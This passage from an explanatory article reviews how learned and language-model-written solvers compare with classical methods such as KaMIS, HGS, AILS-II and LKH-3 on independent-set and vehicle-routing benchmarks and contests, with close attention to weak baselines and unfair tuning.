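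The table shows the average set size, so higher is better. The first four rows are graphs with links placed evenly at random. "Hard random" graphs come from a generator designed to make the problem difficult. The last row uses real discussion networks from Reddit.

| Graphs | Greedy | KaMIS | iSCO | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes, degree 10 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
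| 1,000 nodes, degree 10 | 303.3 | 316.1 | 315.6 | 311.3 | 297.0 | 303.9 | 311.7 |
| 1,000 nodes, degree 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| 3,000 nodes, degree 100 | 183.6 | 201.5 | 200.4 | 190.8 | 184.0 | 171.4 | 194.1 |
| Hard random, 800–1,200 nodes | 39.2 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| Reddit, about 500 nodes | 350.7 | 350.7 | 350.7 | 350.7 | 343.4 | 350.7 | 350.7 |

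On graphs with 1,000 nodes and degree 100, LwD found sets 5.4% larger than the greedy rule's but 4.1% smaller than those of KaMIS, while DIFUSCO lost to the greedy rule. On the hard random graphs, all four learned methods lost to the greedy rule. DiffUCO's results at degree 100 come from networks trained on other graphs, so DiffUCO may be capable of better results. LwD's training on the 3,000-node graphs ended early.

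iSCO came within 1% of KaMIS on all the evenly random graphs in the table without any training. A fast GPU search can therefore nearly match the specialist, and a neural method that only equals iSCO has not shown that learning helps.

The Reddit graphs are of little use for comparing the methods, because even the greedy rule solves them almost perfectly. Wu, Zhao and Arora found few harder real datasets with enough graphs for training, so it is still unclear how the methods would compare on difficult graphs from industry.

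The study also leaves speed after training unresolved, because it compares solution quality under generous limits rather than after equal time. LwD's four-second average in the earlier test suggests that a trained network might still be useful to someone who needs an answer in seconds.

### Why some networks resemble the greedy rule

Wu, Zhao and Arora compared the networks' choices with the greedy rule's to see why some networks did no better than the rule. The comparison is easy for LTFT because it adds nodes one by one. On most of the evenly random graphs with a degree of at least 30, LTFT picked a node with the fewest remaining links, as the greedy rule does, in more than 85% of steps. LTFT, which was trained on thousands of graphs, had therefore learned something close to the greedy rule.

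KaMIS and the diffusion models don't build their sets in a fixed order, so the researchers reconstructed one. They call this serialization:

1. Among the nodes in the finished set, take the one with the fewest links.
2. Record whether any other node in the remaining graph has fewer.
3. Delete the node and its neighbours, and repeat until the set is used up.

If the answer in step 2 is no, the greedy rule could have made the same choice. Ties can change the order, so the program repeats the procedure 100 times and keeps the order that agrees most with the rule.

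The best methods, KaMIS and iSCO, often depart from the greedy rule in the first third of their choices and mostly agree with it afterwards. LwD shows the same pattern, while DIFUSCO rarely agrees with the rule at any stage. This suggests that only the early choices need foresight, but the order of the choices is a reconstruction, and the analysis doesn't prove that the pattern causes good results.

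Adding a simple local search to the finished solutions helped DIFUSCO most, since it had missed many easy improvements. On graphs with 3,000 nodes and degree 30, its average independent set grew from 413 to 443 nodes. The greedy rule with the same local search reached 456, and KaMIS reached 493.

### Graphs that defeat KaMIS

KaMIS is a strong baseline, but its solutions are not always optimal. In *SailSearch*, Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) built graphs with a known optimum by converting systems of equations into graphs. Each equation has three yes-or-no variables and specifies whether the number of "yes" values is odd or even. Four combinations of values satisfy each equation, and each combination becomes a node. Links join all combinations from the same equation, and many combinations from different equations that give a shared variable different values. The largest independent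 set then contains exactly one node per equation and gives the solution of the system.

The researchers ran 13 configurations of KaMIS and other general solvers for eight hours per run. None found an optimum on any of nine graphs. On the seven largest, with 1,752 to 3,996 nodes, the best sets were 5 to 15 nodes (1.1% to 1.6%) smaller than the optimum. A program that recognizes the hidden equations solves every graph in less than 0.08 seconds by ordinary elimination of variables. So a new method could beat KaMIS by more than 1% on some graphs, although the method that does so here is again classical.

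### What local information can't reveal

The original Schuetz network has only two rounds of message passing, so on a graph with three links per node, its output for each node depends on at most ten nodes: the node itself, three neighbours and six neighbours of neighbours. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, shows that on random graphs where every node has d links, a network with any fixed number of rounds finds an independent set at most about half the optimal size when the number of nodes is very large and d is large too. Wider layers or better training can't raise this limit.

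The proof depends on what Gamarnik calls the overlap gap property. On these graphs, any two sufficiently large independent sets share either many nodes or few, never an intermediate number. If a local method that starts from random numbers at the nodes always found such a large set, we could replace those numbers one at a time. Each replacement would affect only nearby decisions, so the set would change gradually. By the time all the numbers were new, the method should have arrived at a very different set, so at some point its overlap with the original set must have been intermediate. That is impossible, so the method can't always find sets that large. The first version of this argument ruled out sets above 85% of the optimum, and a refinement that compares more than two sets lowered the limit to 50%.

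The limit applies to much more than GNNs. A greedy rule that picks nodes at random also reaches half the optimum on these graphs, and no known fast algorithm does substantially better. The theorem therefore suggests that a shallow GNN can do little better than greedy rules on very large graphs, but it doesn't explain why GNNs do worse.

It also says little about graphs of ordinary size. In the limit, half the optimum is n × ln(d)/d, which for 1,000 nodes and degree 100 is

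1,000 × 4.61/100 ≈ 46 nodes

Every method in Wu, Zhao and Arora's table exceeds this figure, including DIFUSCO with 55. They point out that one proof behind the related conjecture for fast algorithms assumes a degree above e^20, or about 485 million. Nobody has proved the overlap gap property for small degrees such as five, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute over the Schuetz network either. It also doesn't cover ordinary maximum cut, because Gamarnik's result applies only to a variant in which each link joins an even number of nodes, four or more.

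A network can escape the theorem if its number of rounds grows with the graph, but deep GNNs are hard to train. George and Cantwell (2026), in *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization*, tested this on maximum cut with 8,192 nodes. Their simple baseline starts with a random number x at each node and repeats one step many times:

new x = old x − average x of the neighbours

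The baseline pushes linked nodes towards opposite signs, and the final signs give the two groups. Ordinary GNNs of the usual depth, up to about eight layers, did worse than this baseline. At much greater depths, training failed and the cuts were no better than random. The baseline is itself a very deep GNN with fixed parameters, so good parameters clearly existed, but training had not found them.

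George and Cantwell then set the network's initial parameters so that the untrained network carried out the baseline calculation. With 256 layers, training now improved on the baseline. A second hybrid, built around a stronger classical message-passing method, did better still and outperformed other deep-learning approaches. Simulated annealing generally did as well with the same amount of computing.

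## Shared benchmarks and open competitions

When critics repeat a test, they pick the problems and run the neural network themselves, so a careless choice can handicap it, just as its developers can handicap a classical solver. Schuetz and colleagues objected that their critics had singled out an unrepresentative problem. Shared benchmarks and competitions reduce this risk. A shared benchmark takes its instances from existing collections and gives every method the same time limit. In a competition, the organizers choose the instances and each team tunes its own method, so no team can blame a poor result on a rival's careless setup.

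### FrontierCO

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCO*, compared 16 learned methods with leading classical solvers on eight problems. Four of these are independent sets, the two standard routing problems and flexible job shops. The other four are:

- dominating set: find the smallest group of nodes such that every other node has a link to the group
- facility location: decide which warehouses to open, and which customers each one serves, at the lowest total cost
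- p-median: choose a fixed number of sites so that customers are as close to them as possible
- Steiner tree: connect a given set of points at the lowest cost, using extra junctions where they help

The test instances come from public libraries, earlier contests and published papers. Feng and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks, including ML4CO-Bench-101 (2025), rely mostly on artificial instances instead. The easy sets contain instances that good classical solvers can now handle, and the hard sets contain instances that remain difficult for them. The largest travelling salesman instance has ten million cities.

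Every method had one hour per instance and one CPU core, and the neural solvers also had a GPU. Some of the researchers had helped develop three of the networks, so they had no obvious reason to make learning look bad. However, they used the developers' pretrained versions of most networks, so the networks were often tested on instances unlike their training data.

FrontierCO defines the gap differently from most routing papers. It divides by the larger of the two costs, which in a minimization problem is normally the cost of the solution found:

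FrontierCO gap = |cost of the solution − best-known cost| / larger of the two costs

usual gap = FrontierCO gap / (1 − FrontierCO gap)

If the best-known route is 100 km long, a 200 km route has a gap of 50% by this definition and 100% by the usual one. Small gaps are nearly the same under both. A method that finds no valid solution in time is given a gap of 100%. The table gives average gaps by FrontierCO's definition, first for the easy set and then for the hard set. The last two columns show the best learned method on each set, chosen after the results were known.

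| Problem | Classical solver | Best neural solver | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | KaMIS: 1.5% / 2.7% | 6.3% / 5.2% | 1.3% / 4.0% |
| Dominating set | Gurobi: 0.0% / 0.6% | 66.2% / 100% | 6.2% / 5.7% |
| Travelling salesman | LKH-3: 0.03% / 2.9% | 2.5% / 21.3% | 5.7% / 32.0% |
| Vehicle routing | HGS: 0.1% / 6.7% | 2.0% / 11.4% | 3.9% / 6.5% |
| Facility location | Gurobi: 0.0% / 0.01% | 3.2% / 55.4% | 7.3% / 7.4% |
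| p-median | GB21-MH: 0.5% / 0.3% | 42.9% / 100% | 2.8% / 70.6% |
| Flexible job shop | CPLEX: 0.0% / 0.01% | 12.8% / 1.0% | 5.1% / 1.1% |
| Steiner tree | SCIP-Jack: 0.0% / 0.5% | 14.0% / 13.1% | 8.3% / 5.8% |

The classical solver won on 14 of the 16 sets, and no neural solver won on any. Agents in which a language model writes a solver program won on the other two. On the easy independent-set problems, the agent beat KaMIS by 0.2 percentage points. KaMIS typically stopped after about four minutes, while the agent's program used the full hour, so the extra time may explain the difference.

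The neural solvers came closest on the hard scheduling instances. L-RHO, a hybrid method that plans a long schedule one stretch at a time, reached a gap of 1.0% after about a minute, whereas CPLEX ran for an hour. This could be a real speed advantage, but Feng and colleagues do not report how good CPLEX's schedule was after the first minute.

They did run that kind of test for the travelling salesman problem. On 11 instances with 1,002 to 18,512 points, a fast version of LKH-3 took at most five seconds and had gaps of 0.1% to 2.3%. It was faster and had a smaller gap than all three neural solvers on every instance. On the largest instance, SIL took 41 seconds and had a gap of 5.6%, while LEHD took 79 minutes and had a gap of 29.6%. Each solver worked on one instance at a time, so the test leaves out the large batches of small instances where networks do best.

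LEHD also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of instances. Its developers reported a gap of 0.72% on a standard set of artificial instances, but in FrontierCO the gap was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard one. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the increase to distribution shift, because earlier tests used artificial instances of the same size as those in training. The 77% also counts each failure as a gap of 100%. LEHD adds one stop at a time, so the instance with ten million cities would need ten million runs of the network, and LEHD found no route within the hour.

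### Simple methods with and without a network

Feng and colleagues removed the neural networks from two hybrid methods to see what the networks contribute. DIFUSCO's network produces a route, and a simple local search called 2-opt improves it by replacing two links at a time. GCNN's network works inside SCIP, a free exact solver, and chooses how to split each problem into smaller ones.

| Version | Travelling salesman, easy set | Facility location, easy set |
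|---|---|---|
| Without the network | 2-opt: 20.09% | SCIP: 6.50% |
| With the network | DIFUSCO: 4.19% | GCNN: 3.22% |
| Strong classical solver | LKH-3: 0.03% | Gurobi: 0.00% |

The network makes a clear difference in both cases. It shortens the 2-opt routes by roughly 17%, but they are still about 4% longer than LKH-3's.

Even the gain over 2-opt may be overstated, because 20.09%, or about 25% by the usual definition, is a poor result for a local search. In tests by Ba and colleagues, random insertion, which does not improve a finished route, had gaps of only 15% to 16% on standard instances of similar size. A better starting route for 2-opt would probably have reduced the network's contribution.

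On the hard facility-location set, GCNN and two other networks that guide SCIP had the same average gap, 55.35%. SCIP probably spent the hour on work before the first split, so the networks could not influence the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether GNNs can learn structure that goes beyond nearby nodes by training two networks to predict the extra junctions in a Steiner tree. The network trained on points in a plane learned quickly, but the one trained on graphs not laid out in a plane, such as high-dimensional cubes, made no progress. This fits the results on dominating sets, where the graphs also have no such layout and the best network's gap was 66%.

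### Is HGS a strong baseline for 30,000 customers?

The hard vehicle routing set has ten instances based on parcel deliveries in Belgium, with 3,000 to 30,000 customers each. On this set, a program written by the agent FunSearch had a gap of 6.52%, compared with 6.74% for HGS. Feng and colleagues present this as evidence that language models can outperform the best human-designed solvers. The program's routes were about 0.2% shorter than those from HGS.

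HGS is the best solver for 100 customers, but all of these instances have more than the 1,000 it was designed for. CVRPLib, an online library of routing instances, announced five families of methods for producing the starting solutions in its 2026 contest on instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. It listed HGS only "with decomposition", which means splitting a large instance into smaller ones and solving those separately. The others were local-search methods, most of them designed for large instances.

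Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) ran HGS without decomposition in the comparison published in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*. AILS-II produced 93 of the 100 starting solutions, two versions of another local search, FILO and FILO2, produced the other seven, and HGS produced none. HGS's average gap rose from 0.8% on the smaller half of the instances to 2.0% on the larger half, while AILS-II's stayed below 0.1% on both.

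For the Belgian instances themselves, *AILS-II* (2022), the paper that introduced that method, gives results from runs of 17 to 56 hours:

| Instance | Customers | HGS | AILS-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp1 | 6,000 | 1.10% | 0.13% |
| Antwerp2 | 7,000 | 3.12% | 0.38% |
| Brussels1 | 15,000 | 3.29% | 0.09% |
| Brussels2 | 16,000 | 4.49% | 0.48% |
| Flanders1 | 20,000 | 2.87% | 0.06% |

These runs were much longer than one hour, so AILS-II would do worse within FrontierCO's one-hour limit. The six largest routing instances in the tests by Ba and colleagues are a closer comparison. HGS did about as badly on them as in FrontierCO, but AILS-II's gap was only 1.58%. If AILS-II did equally well on the FrontierCO set, FunSearch's routes would be about 5% longer than AILS-II's.

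HGS without decomposition is therefore a weak baseline at this size, and FunSearch's win over it does not show progress beyond the best classical methods. It is still remarkable that a language model wrote a program this good after only 64 rounds of revision, using practice instances with at most 500 customers. But the result was not reliable, since the other two agents had gaps of 10% and 27.5% on the same set. FunSearch's program was an iterated local search, a classical design that AILS-II also uses. All three agents used o4-mini, a language model from 2025, so newer models might write better programs.

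### Three earlier contests

William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won Amazon's 2021 last-mile challenge with a local search based on Helsgaun's LKH, although the task looked ideal for machine learning. Teams received about 6,000 past delivery routes and had to predict the order in which drivers visited their stops on new ones. The score rewarded similarity to the routes of good drivers, who know about parking and traffic, so the shortest route would not necessarily win. The winners studied the data to find the drivers' habits, such as finishing one delivery zone before starting the next, and penalized routes that broke them. Their result shows that useful information can be extracted from past routes without a neural network.

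In 2022, the research centre DIMACS held a challenge with a track for the capacitated vehicle routing problem. Eight teams reached the final phase, and DIMACS let them install their solvers on its own machines, according to its *CVRP competition updates* (2022). CVRPLib later pointed out that all the finalists used classical search methods. HGS was the dominant approach on all but the largest instances, where iterated local search did better, according to DIMACS's *Highlights from the Challenge & beyond*. A team from the logistics company ORTEC won a separate track with delivery windows, also with a solver based on HGS. Its members included Wouter Kool, who had introduced the attention model four years earlier.

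The list of finalists doesn't show how many learned methods failed to qualify or how many developers never entered. The EURO Meets NeurIPS contest later in 2022 tried to attract both communities. The organizers' paper, *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 VRP*, describes the contest's static and dynamic versions of routing with delivery windows. In the static version, all orders are known in advance. In the dynamic version, new orders arrive during the day, and the dispatcher has to decide which to send out now and which to hold in the hope of combining them with later orders.

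A learned method won the dynamic version. Its neural network gives each waiting order a value, and a modified HGS then chooses orders and routes that maximize the total value minus the driving cost. The network learned these values by imitating the decisions that would have been optimal if all the day's orders had been known in advance. An improved form of the HGS solver that had won the DIMACS track took first place in the static version.

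This split is informative because the two versions share much of the same routing problem. Learning helped with guessing what future orders would make it worthwhile to wait, which a routing solver cannot do alone. The winner was a hybrid method that beat rivals tuned by their own developers, so its advantage is less likely to reflect a weak baseline than a gain reported in an ordinary paper is.

### The CVRPLib challenge

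CVRPLib's own contest ran from 12 January to 11 February 2026. The task was to improve the best-known solutions of 100 new instances. The organizers had obtained strong starting solutions by running eight classical solvers 60 times on each instance, for two hours per run.

A team's score on an instance was the number of days it held the record, plus a bonus of five days if it held the record at the end. In an invented example from the rules, one team led for 0.93 days, lost the lead, and then found the final record 5.48 days before the end, scoring 0.93 + 5.48 + 5 = 11.41 days. Another team led for 4.19 days and later for 6.95 days, scoring 11.14 days even though it lost the record. The system therefore rewards finding good solutions early almost as much as finding the best one.

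Nineteen teams registered, and seven of them set at least one record. The table shows the six that held a record at the end.

| Team | Score (days) | Final records | Classical core | Learned or machine-written part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptVerse-CityU | 1,800 | 51 | AILS-II, HGS, FILO2 | Three rules in AILS-II, written by a language model |
| TQrouting | 904 | 27 | HGS and local search | Learned method for splitting up instances |
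| Sub-Appro | 267 | 6 | AILS-II | One rule in AILS-II, written by a language model |
| AILSII+ | 156 | 8 | AILS-II, rewritten in C | None reported |
| AILS-HGS | 104 | 4 | AILS-II, HGS | None reported |
| Galileo | 76 | 3 | FILO2 | None |

None of these entries used a neural network to build routes. The top three combined classical search with some form of machine learning, and together they held 84 of the 99 new records. Queiroga and colleagues conclude that automated heuristic design is very promising for large instances when researchers combine it with mature classical methods.

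Judging by the published costs, a month of competition improved the starting solutions by only 0.085% on average and 0.419% at most.

### What the learned parts contributed

The language model's contribution is easier to follow with some detail about AILS-II. The program keeps one current plan. In each round it removes some customers, puts them back elsewhere and improves the result by local search. It then accepts the new plan if the cost is no higher than

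threshold = b + η × (a − b)

where b is the lowest cost in recent rounds, a is the average cost after local search, and η falls over time. With b = 100, a = 102 and η = 0.5, the program accepts any plan that costs up to 101. Accepting slightly worse plans helps it escape from dead ends.

*A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components*, by An, Chen and colleagues, describes the winning entry. The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of three rules, which decide which plans to accept, how many customers to remove, and which customers to remove. They tested about 200 candidates for each rule. Each test started from a plan that AILS-II had already spent five days improving and measured how much the candidate could improve it in another hour. One successful rule removes a continuous stretch of customers from a single route, working outwards in both directions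 from a chosen customer.

During the contest, 17 program variants worked on each instance, and most of them exchanged their best plans through a shared database. The team reports what percentage of its improvements came from each variant in each period:

| Period | AILS-II with machine-written rules | HGS | Other AILS-II variants and FILO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–2 | 63% | 5% | 47% |
| Days 3–6 | 6% | 48% | 53% |
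| Days 7–12 | 15% | 38% | 56% |
| Days 13–18 | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| Days 19–24 | 32% | 16% | 35% |
| Days 25–30 | 8% | 11% | 25% |

The figures are only a rough guide. Each row should add up to 100%, but the totals range from 43% to 121%, and An and colleagues do not explain why.

The machine-written acceptance rule seems to have mattered most at the start. Two variants that used it produced 28% and 29% of the improvements in the first two days, while two otherwise similar variants, in which people had set η to a low value, produced 16% and 15%. All four could use the same amount of computing, so this comparison is the closest to a fair test in the report. After day two, the machine-written acceptance rule produced no improvements, while the low-η variants continued to find some. The scoring system gave a lot of weight to early records, so the rule probably helped the team's score more than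 its final solutions. The machine-written removal rule was more useful late in the contest, when it produced 32% of the improvements in days 19 to 24.

HGS had the largest share of any single variant from day 3 to day 12, although it did badly on its own at this size. In the contest it could start from plans that other variants had already improved. A solver's rank as a stand-alone baseline can therefore be a poor guide to its value in a larger system.

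There is less evidence about the other two entries that used machine learning. *TQrouting* (Tadumadze, Somov and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned method that looks for groups of customers who would probably not share a route with anyone outside the group. It splits large groups again, solves the smallest ones first, and then merges and improves the results. TQrouting held up to 70 records at once, according to the same team's *Description of TQrouting's Hardware and Runs during the CVRPLib BKS Challenge* (2026), but neither document gives results for the same solver with a simpler way of splitting. The AILS-HGS entry used a simpler way, grouping routes whose centres were close together (Surendran, *Route-Centroid Partitioning with AILS-II Global Search and Parallel HGS Intensification*), and won four final records. But the two entries differ in so many other ways that comparing their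 scores doesn't show how much learning helped.

Sub-Appro finished third and did not publish a final report. It ranked ahead of AILSII+ because it held records for longer, although AILSII+ ended with eight records to Sub-Appro's six. AILSII+ had no reported machine-written part.

### Contests without a computing limit

The CVRPLib challenge set no limit on computing power. The winners used about 42,600 days of processor time, or 426 days per instance. The organizers had given AILS-II five days per instance to produce the starting solutions. Running the original AILS-II 85 times as long would surely have produced some of the improvement, but no team reported that test. It is therefore unclear from the contest how much of the winning margin came from the language model, the shared database or Huawei's computer cluster.

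CVRPLib argued in advance that extra processors help only up to a point, because a fundamentally inferior method would stop improving. The Galileo team's result supports this. Accorsi, Laganà and colleagues report in *FILO2xe for Galileo* that the team ran its solver on up to 100 cloud machines with a $10,000 budget. Its best solutions were on average 0.117% above the final records, while the starting solutions, nearly all from AILS-II, were about 0.085% above them. Even with more computing, FILO2 did not beat AILS-II on average. But the argument doesn't apply to comparisons among the four teams, out of six, that used AILS-II.

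Winning individual records did not require much processor time. Surendran worked alone and used about 239 hours on a 32-core machine, which is less than 1% of the winners' processor time even if every core was busy throughout.

The records are probably close to optimal, although nobody has proved it. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) lists new records for five of the 100 instances in November 2026, each at most 0.022% below the contest's final value. One person set two of these by using exact methods and HGS to rework small parts of the existing plans. The page calls this "AI-assisted" re-optimization but does not explain what the AI did.

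An ordinary two-hour run of AILS-II on one processor core ends about 0.16% above the final records on average. If those records are nearly optimal, a new method could improve on that result only slightly. A company that already uses AILS-II in this way could save almost nothing by switching to the winning system. It might gain more from a method that finds good routes within a few minutes, but the contest did not test that.

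## Language models that write parts of classical solvers

The neural solvers described so far use a trained network while they solve a problem. In a newer approach, a language model writes code for one part of a classical solver beforehand. The finished program runs on an ordinary processor and needs no AI. Two of the top three teams in the CVRPLib challenge used rules written this way.

The search for good code is a loop:

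1. A researcher picks one part of a solver, such as the rule for removing customers from a plan, and leaves the rest unchanged.
2. The language model writes many versions of that part.
3. The solver runs with each version on a set of practice instances, and a program records the average cost.
4. The language model receives the best versions, changes or combines them, and the process returns to step 3.

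The natural baseline is the original solver, which is often strong. But the loop also fits the solver to the practice instances, as parameter tuning would. A fair test therefore tunes the original solver with the same effort, for example by automatically searching for good parameter values, and compares the two solvers on instances that were not used to tune either one.

### How VRPAgent finds its rules

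*VRPAGENT* (Berto, Hottung and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to standard vehicle routing, routing with delivery windows, and a version in which vans may skip customers but earn a prize for each visit. The solver starts with one route per customer. It repeatedly removes some customers, puts them in an order, and reinserts each one where it adds the least cost. It keeps the new plan if that plan is better, and occasionally if it is worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only the removal and ordering rules. The rest of the solver is fixed and makes sure every plan is valid.

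The search begins with 100 pairs of rules and keeps the best ten in each round. The language model writes 30 new pairs by combining one of the ten with a weaker pair, taking most of the ideas from the better one. It also makes one small change to each of the ten, such as adding a mechanism, removing one or adjusting parameters, and the changed version replaces the original only if it scores better. The score, where lower is better, is

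score = average cost on 64 practice instances + 0.0002 × lines of code

The second term penalizes long programs. A 250-line program receives a penalty of 0.05, as large as VRPAgent's final lead over the best hand-written solver on instances with 500 customers.

Over 40 rounds, the loop produces about 1,700 programs. At 20 seconds per practice instance, testing them all takes up to 25 days of processor time. Berto and colleagues ran the search ten times for each problem and used separate validation instances to choose the best result. A shorter search of 20 rounds cost nearly $20, so all ten runs probably cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

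The main baseline was SISRs, a hand-written solver from 2020 that removes stretches of neighbouring customers and reinserts them. The table shows costs relative to SISRs, so negative numbers are savings. The time limits were one, two and four minutes for problems with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 customers. NDS is a hybrid in which a neural network decides which customers to remove and how to order them.

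| Problem | Customers | HGS | NDS, with a GPU | VRPAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 0.00% | −0.20% | −0.12% |
| Standard | 1,000 | 0.84% | −0.07% | −0.19% |
| Standard | 2,000 | 2.33% | −0.07% | −0.11% |
| Delivery windows | 500 | 1.91% | −0.30% | −0.24% |
| Delivery windows | 1,000 | 3.08% | −0.16% | −0.33% |
| Delivery windows | 2,000 | 3.62% | 0.00% | −0.33% |
| Optional customers | 500 | 4.10% | −0.23% | −0.09% |
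| Optional customers | 1,000 | 4.81% | −0.17% | −0.21% |
| Optional customers | 2,000 | 4.78% | −0.06% | −0.32% |

For the last two problems, the HGS column gives results for PyVRP, an open-source solver based on HGS. On the standard problem with 2,000 customers, VRPAgent improves on HGS by 2.4% but on SISRs by only 0.1%. VRPAgent's written code lost to the NDS network at 500 customers but beat it at 1,000 and 2,000, although NDS's developers had trained it separately for each size and VRPAgent's search used only instances with 500 customers.

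Berto and colleagues also put the removal and insertion rules from SISRs into their own solver. The machine-written rules still did better on the practice instances, so faster code around the rules doesn't fully explain the gain. However, SISRs ran with settings from an earlier paper, while VRPAgent's search could adjust its own parameters. The total gain is only 0.1% to 0.3%, so tuning SISRs might remove a good part of it.

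A stronger rival may also exist for the larger instances. CVRPLib planned to use SISRs, among other methods, to produce the starting solutions for its challenge, but none of the best starting solutions came from SISRs. The runs lasted two hours, so the ranking after a few minutes could be different.

Three of VRPAgent's developers, all experienced in designing routing heuristics, examined the winning code. They found it readable and new as a whole, but made mostly of known ideas. Some programs switch at random among up to nine simple rules, and the developers could not tell which rules mattered.

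### New parts for AILS-II, HGS and PyVRP

*Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from AILS-II, which leaves much less room for improvement. AILS-II removes either a random customer's nearest neighbours or a stretch of consecutive customers from a route. GPT-4o wrote replacements for this rule. The best one, used in a solver called AILS-AHD, picks a random customer and collects others from a slowly growing circle.

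On 100 standard instances with up to 1,000 customers, the average gap was 0.0672% for AILS-AHD and 0.0702% for AILS-II. Both ran for three seconds per customer, which is 50 minutes for the largest instances. The 0.003% saving is three metres on a 100-kilometre plan. AILS-AHD was significantly better on nine instances and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 90.

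Not all of this small gain depends on the language model. Xie and colleagues tested a hand-written variant that always removes nearest neighbours, and its gap was 0.0687%. Dropping one of the two original removal methods therefore achieved half of the improvement. The ten practice instances also came from the 100 test instances.

A full test of one rule during the search took almost eight processor hours, so testing 1,000 rules would take nearly a year on one processor. To save time, the researchers stopped poor runs early and used the language model to pick which rules were worth testing. The model was a weak filter. In a trial on 375 rules, it passed 74% of the useful ones but also 67% of the others.

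Run for ten seconds per customer, AILS-AHD also set new records on eight of the ten large Belgian instances. An equally long run of the original AILS-II might have found some of these record solutions too.

In *Refining Hybrid Genetic Search for CVRP via Reinforcement Learning-Finetuned LLM*, Zhu, Zhang and Cao (2026) trained a small language model to write crossover rules for HGS. A crossover rule combines two parent plans into a new one. The model received a reward for code that compiled, a higher one for code that ran, and the highest for code that beat the expert-designed rule. The researchers report that the new rules significantly outperformed the original on instances with up to 1,000 customers, and that the model was better than GPT-4o at writing them. In Vidal's tests, HGS had an average gap of 0.11% at these sizes, so under similar time limits even a perfect crossover rule could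 improve solutions by only about a tenth of a percent.

*PyVRP+* (Malik, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. GPT-4.1 rewrote the parts of PyVRP that select parents, decide which plans survive, and penalize invalid plans. The new version saved 0.33% on standard routing, 2.48% on routing with optional customers and delivery windows, and 2.70% on routing with delivery windows alone. The search used travelling salesman instances, and the tests covered six other routing problems, so the gains can't come from memorizing the test instances.

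The baseline is the weaker part of this study. Average running times were 1 to 17 seconds. On the practice instances, the new parent selection alone shortened the average tour by 2.23%, so the original PyVRP's tours were on average at least that far above the optimum. LKH comes within 0.01% of the optimum on 100-point instances in about a second. In the VRPAgent tests, PyVRP's solutions to problems with delivery windows were also 1.9% to 3.6% worse than those from SISRs, so a version that improves on PyVRP by 2.70% might only match SISRs.

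The search was cheap, at $15 to $20 for each part. Malik and colleagues put the computing time at three to four GPU hours per part. Both figures cover the roughly 100 language model calls needed for one search. They ran five searches for each part and kept the best result, so the totals may have been several times higher.

### Controls for tuning and search effort

VRPAgent and PyVRP+ compare the best version found in a long search with the original solver in its standard settings. Tuning the original can reverse such a result, as it did when LKH with tuned parameters beat NeuroLKH on most test sets. A fair comparison would tune both versions, because otherwise the measured gain combines the effects of better code and better parameters.

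*irace-evo* (2025) shows that the two effects are hard to separate. It combines irace, a program that searches for good parameter values, with a language model that rewrites code. When ten heuristics it had produced for a packing problem were tuned again with a much larger budget, many improved, but on one group of large instances the extra tuning often made the results worse. More tuning therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger baseline, and tuned settings need to be tested on fresh instances.

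In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the elaborate loop is necessary. Their simplest baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Another gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. At equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat specialized search systems in every area they tested, including heuristics for combinatorial optimization. Berto and colleagues found that weakening parts of VRPAgent's search led to worse rules, but they compared the search only with other elaborate loops.

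*Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with a hand-written rule, using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The method improves large route plans piece by piece. A program selects a group of up to ten routes, LKH-3 or HGS reoptimizes them, and any improvement goes back into the full plan. GPT-6 Astra wrote the rule that forms the groups and decides which to try first. An earlier method ranked the groups with a neural network. The hand-written rule groups neighbouring routes and starts with those it has tried least often.

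The search tested 157 proposals in about 22 hours, on up to 90 processor cores, and cost about $110 in model fees. Wang and colleagues used separate instances for search, selection and testing. All methods started from the same plans and had the same time limits, which ranged from 2 minutes for the familiar instances to 20 minutes for those with 2,000 customers. The table shows the average percentage each method saved compared with the starting plan.

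| Test instances | Repair solver | GPT-6 Astra's rule | Hand-written rule | Network trained on even customers | Network trained on clustered and mixed customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type, 500 customers | LKH-3 | 5.20 | 5.27 | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| New type, 500 | LKH-3 | 7.51 | 7.55 | 7.27 | 7.00 |
| New type, 1,000 | LKH-3 | 4.10 | 4.06 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| New type, 2,000 | LKH-3 | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.22 | 2.09 |
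| New type, 2,000 | HGS | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 2.91 |

The networks did best on the type of instance they had trained on. On new types, GPT-6 Astra's rule beat both networks by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points when LKH-3 did the repairs. The differences between GPT-6 Astra's rule and the hand-written rule on new types were too small to distinguish from chance, so the result would count as a clear gain for the language model only if the networks were the only baselines.

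Two other programs from the same search did better in every test. With LKH-3 and 1,000 customers, they beat the hand-written rule by almost 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues added these programs only after seeing test results, so the lead needs confirmation on new instances. The ranking had already changed once, in validation, when the program with the highest score during the search came only sixth on fresh instances of the same type.

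### Writing a whole algorithm

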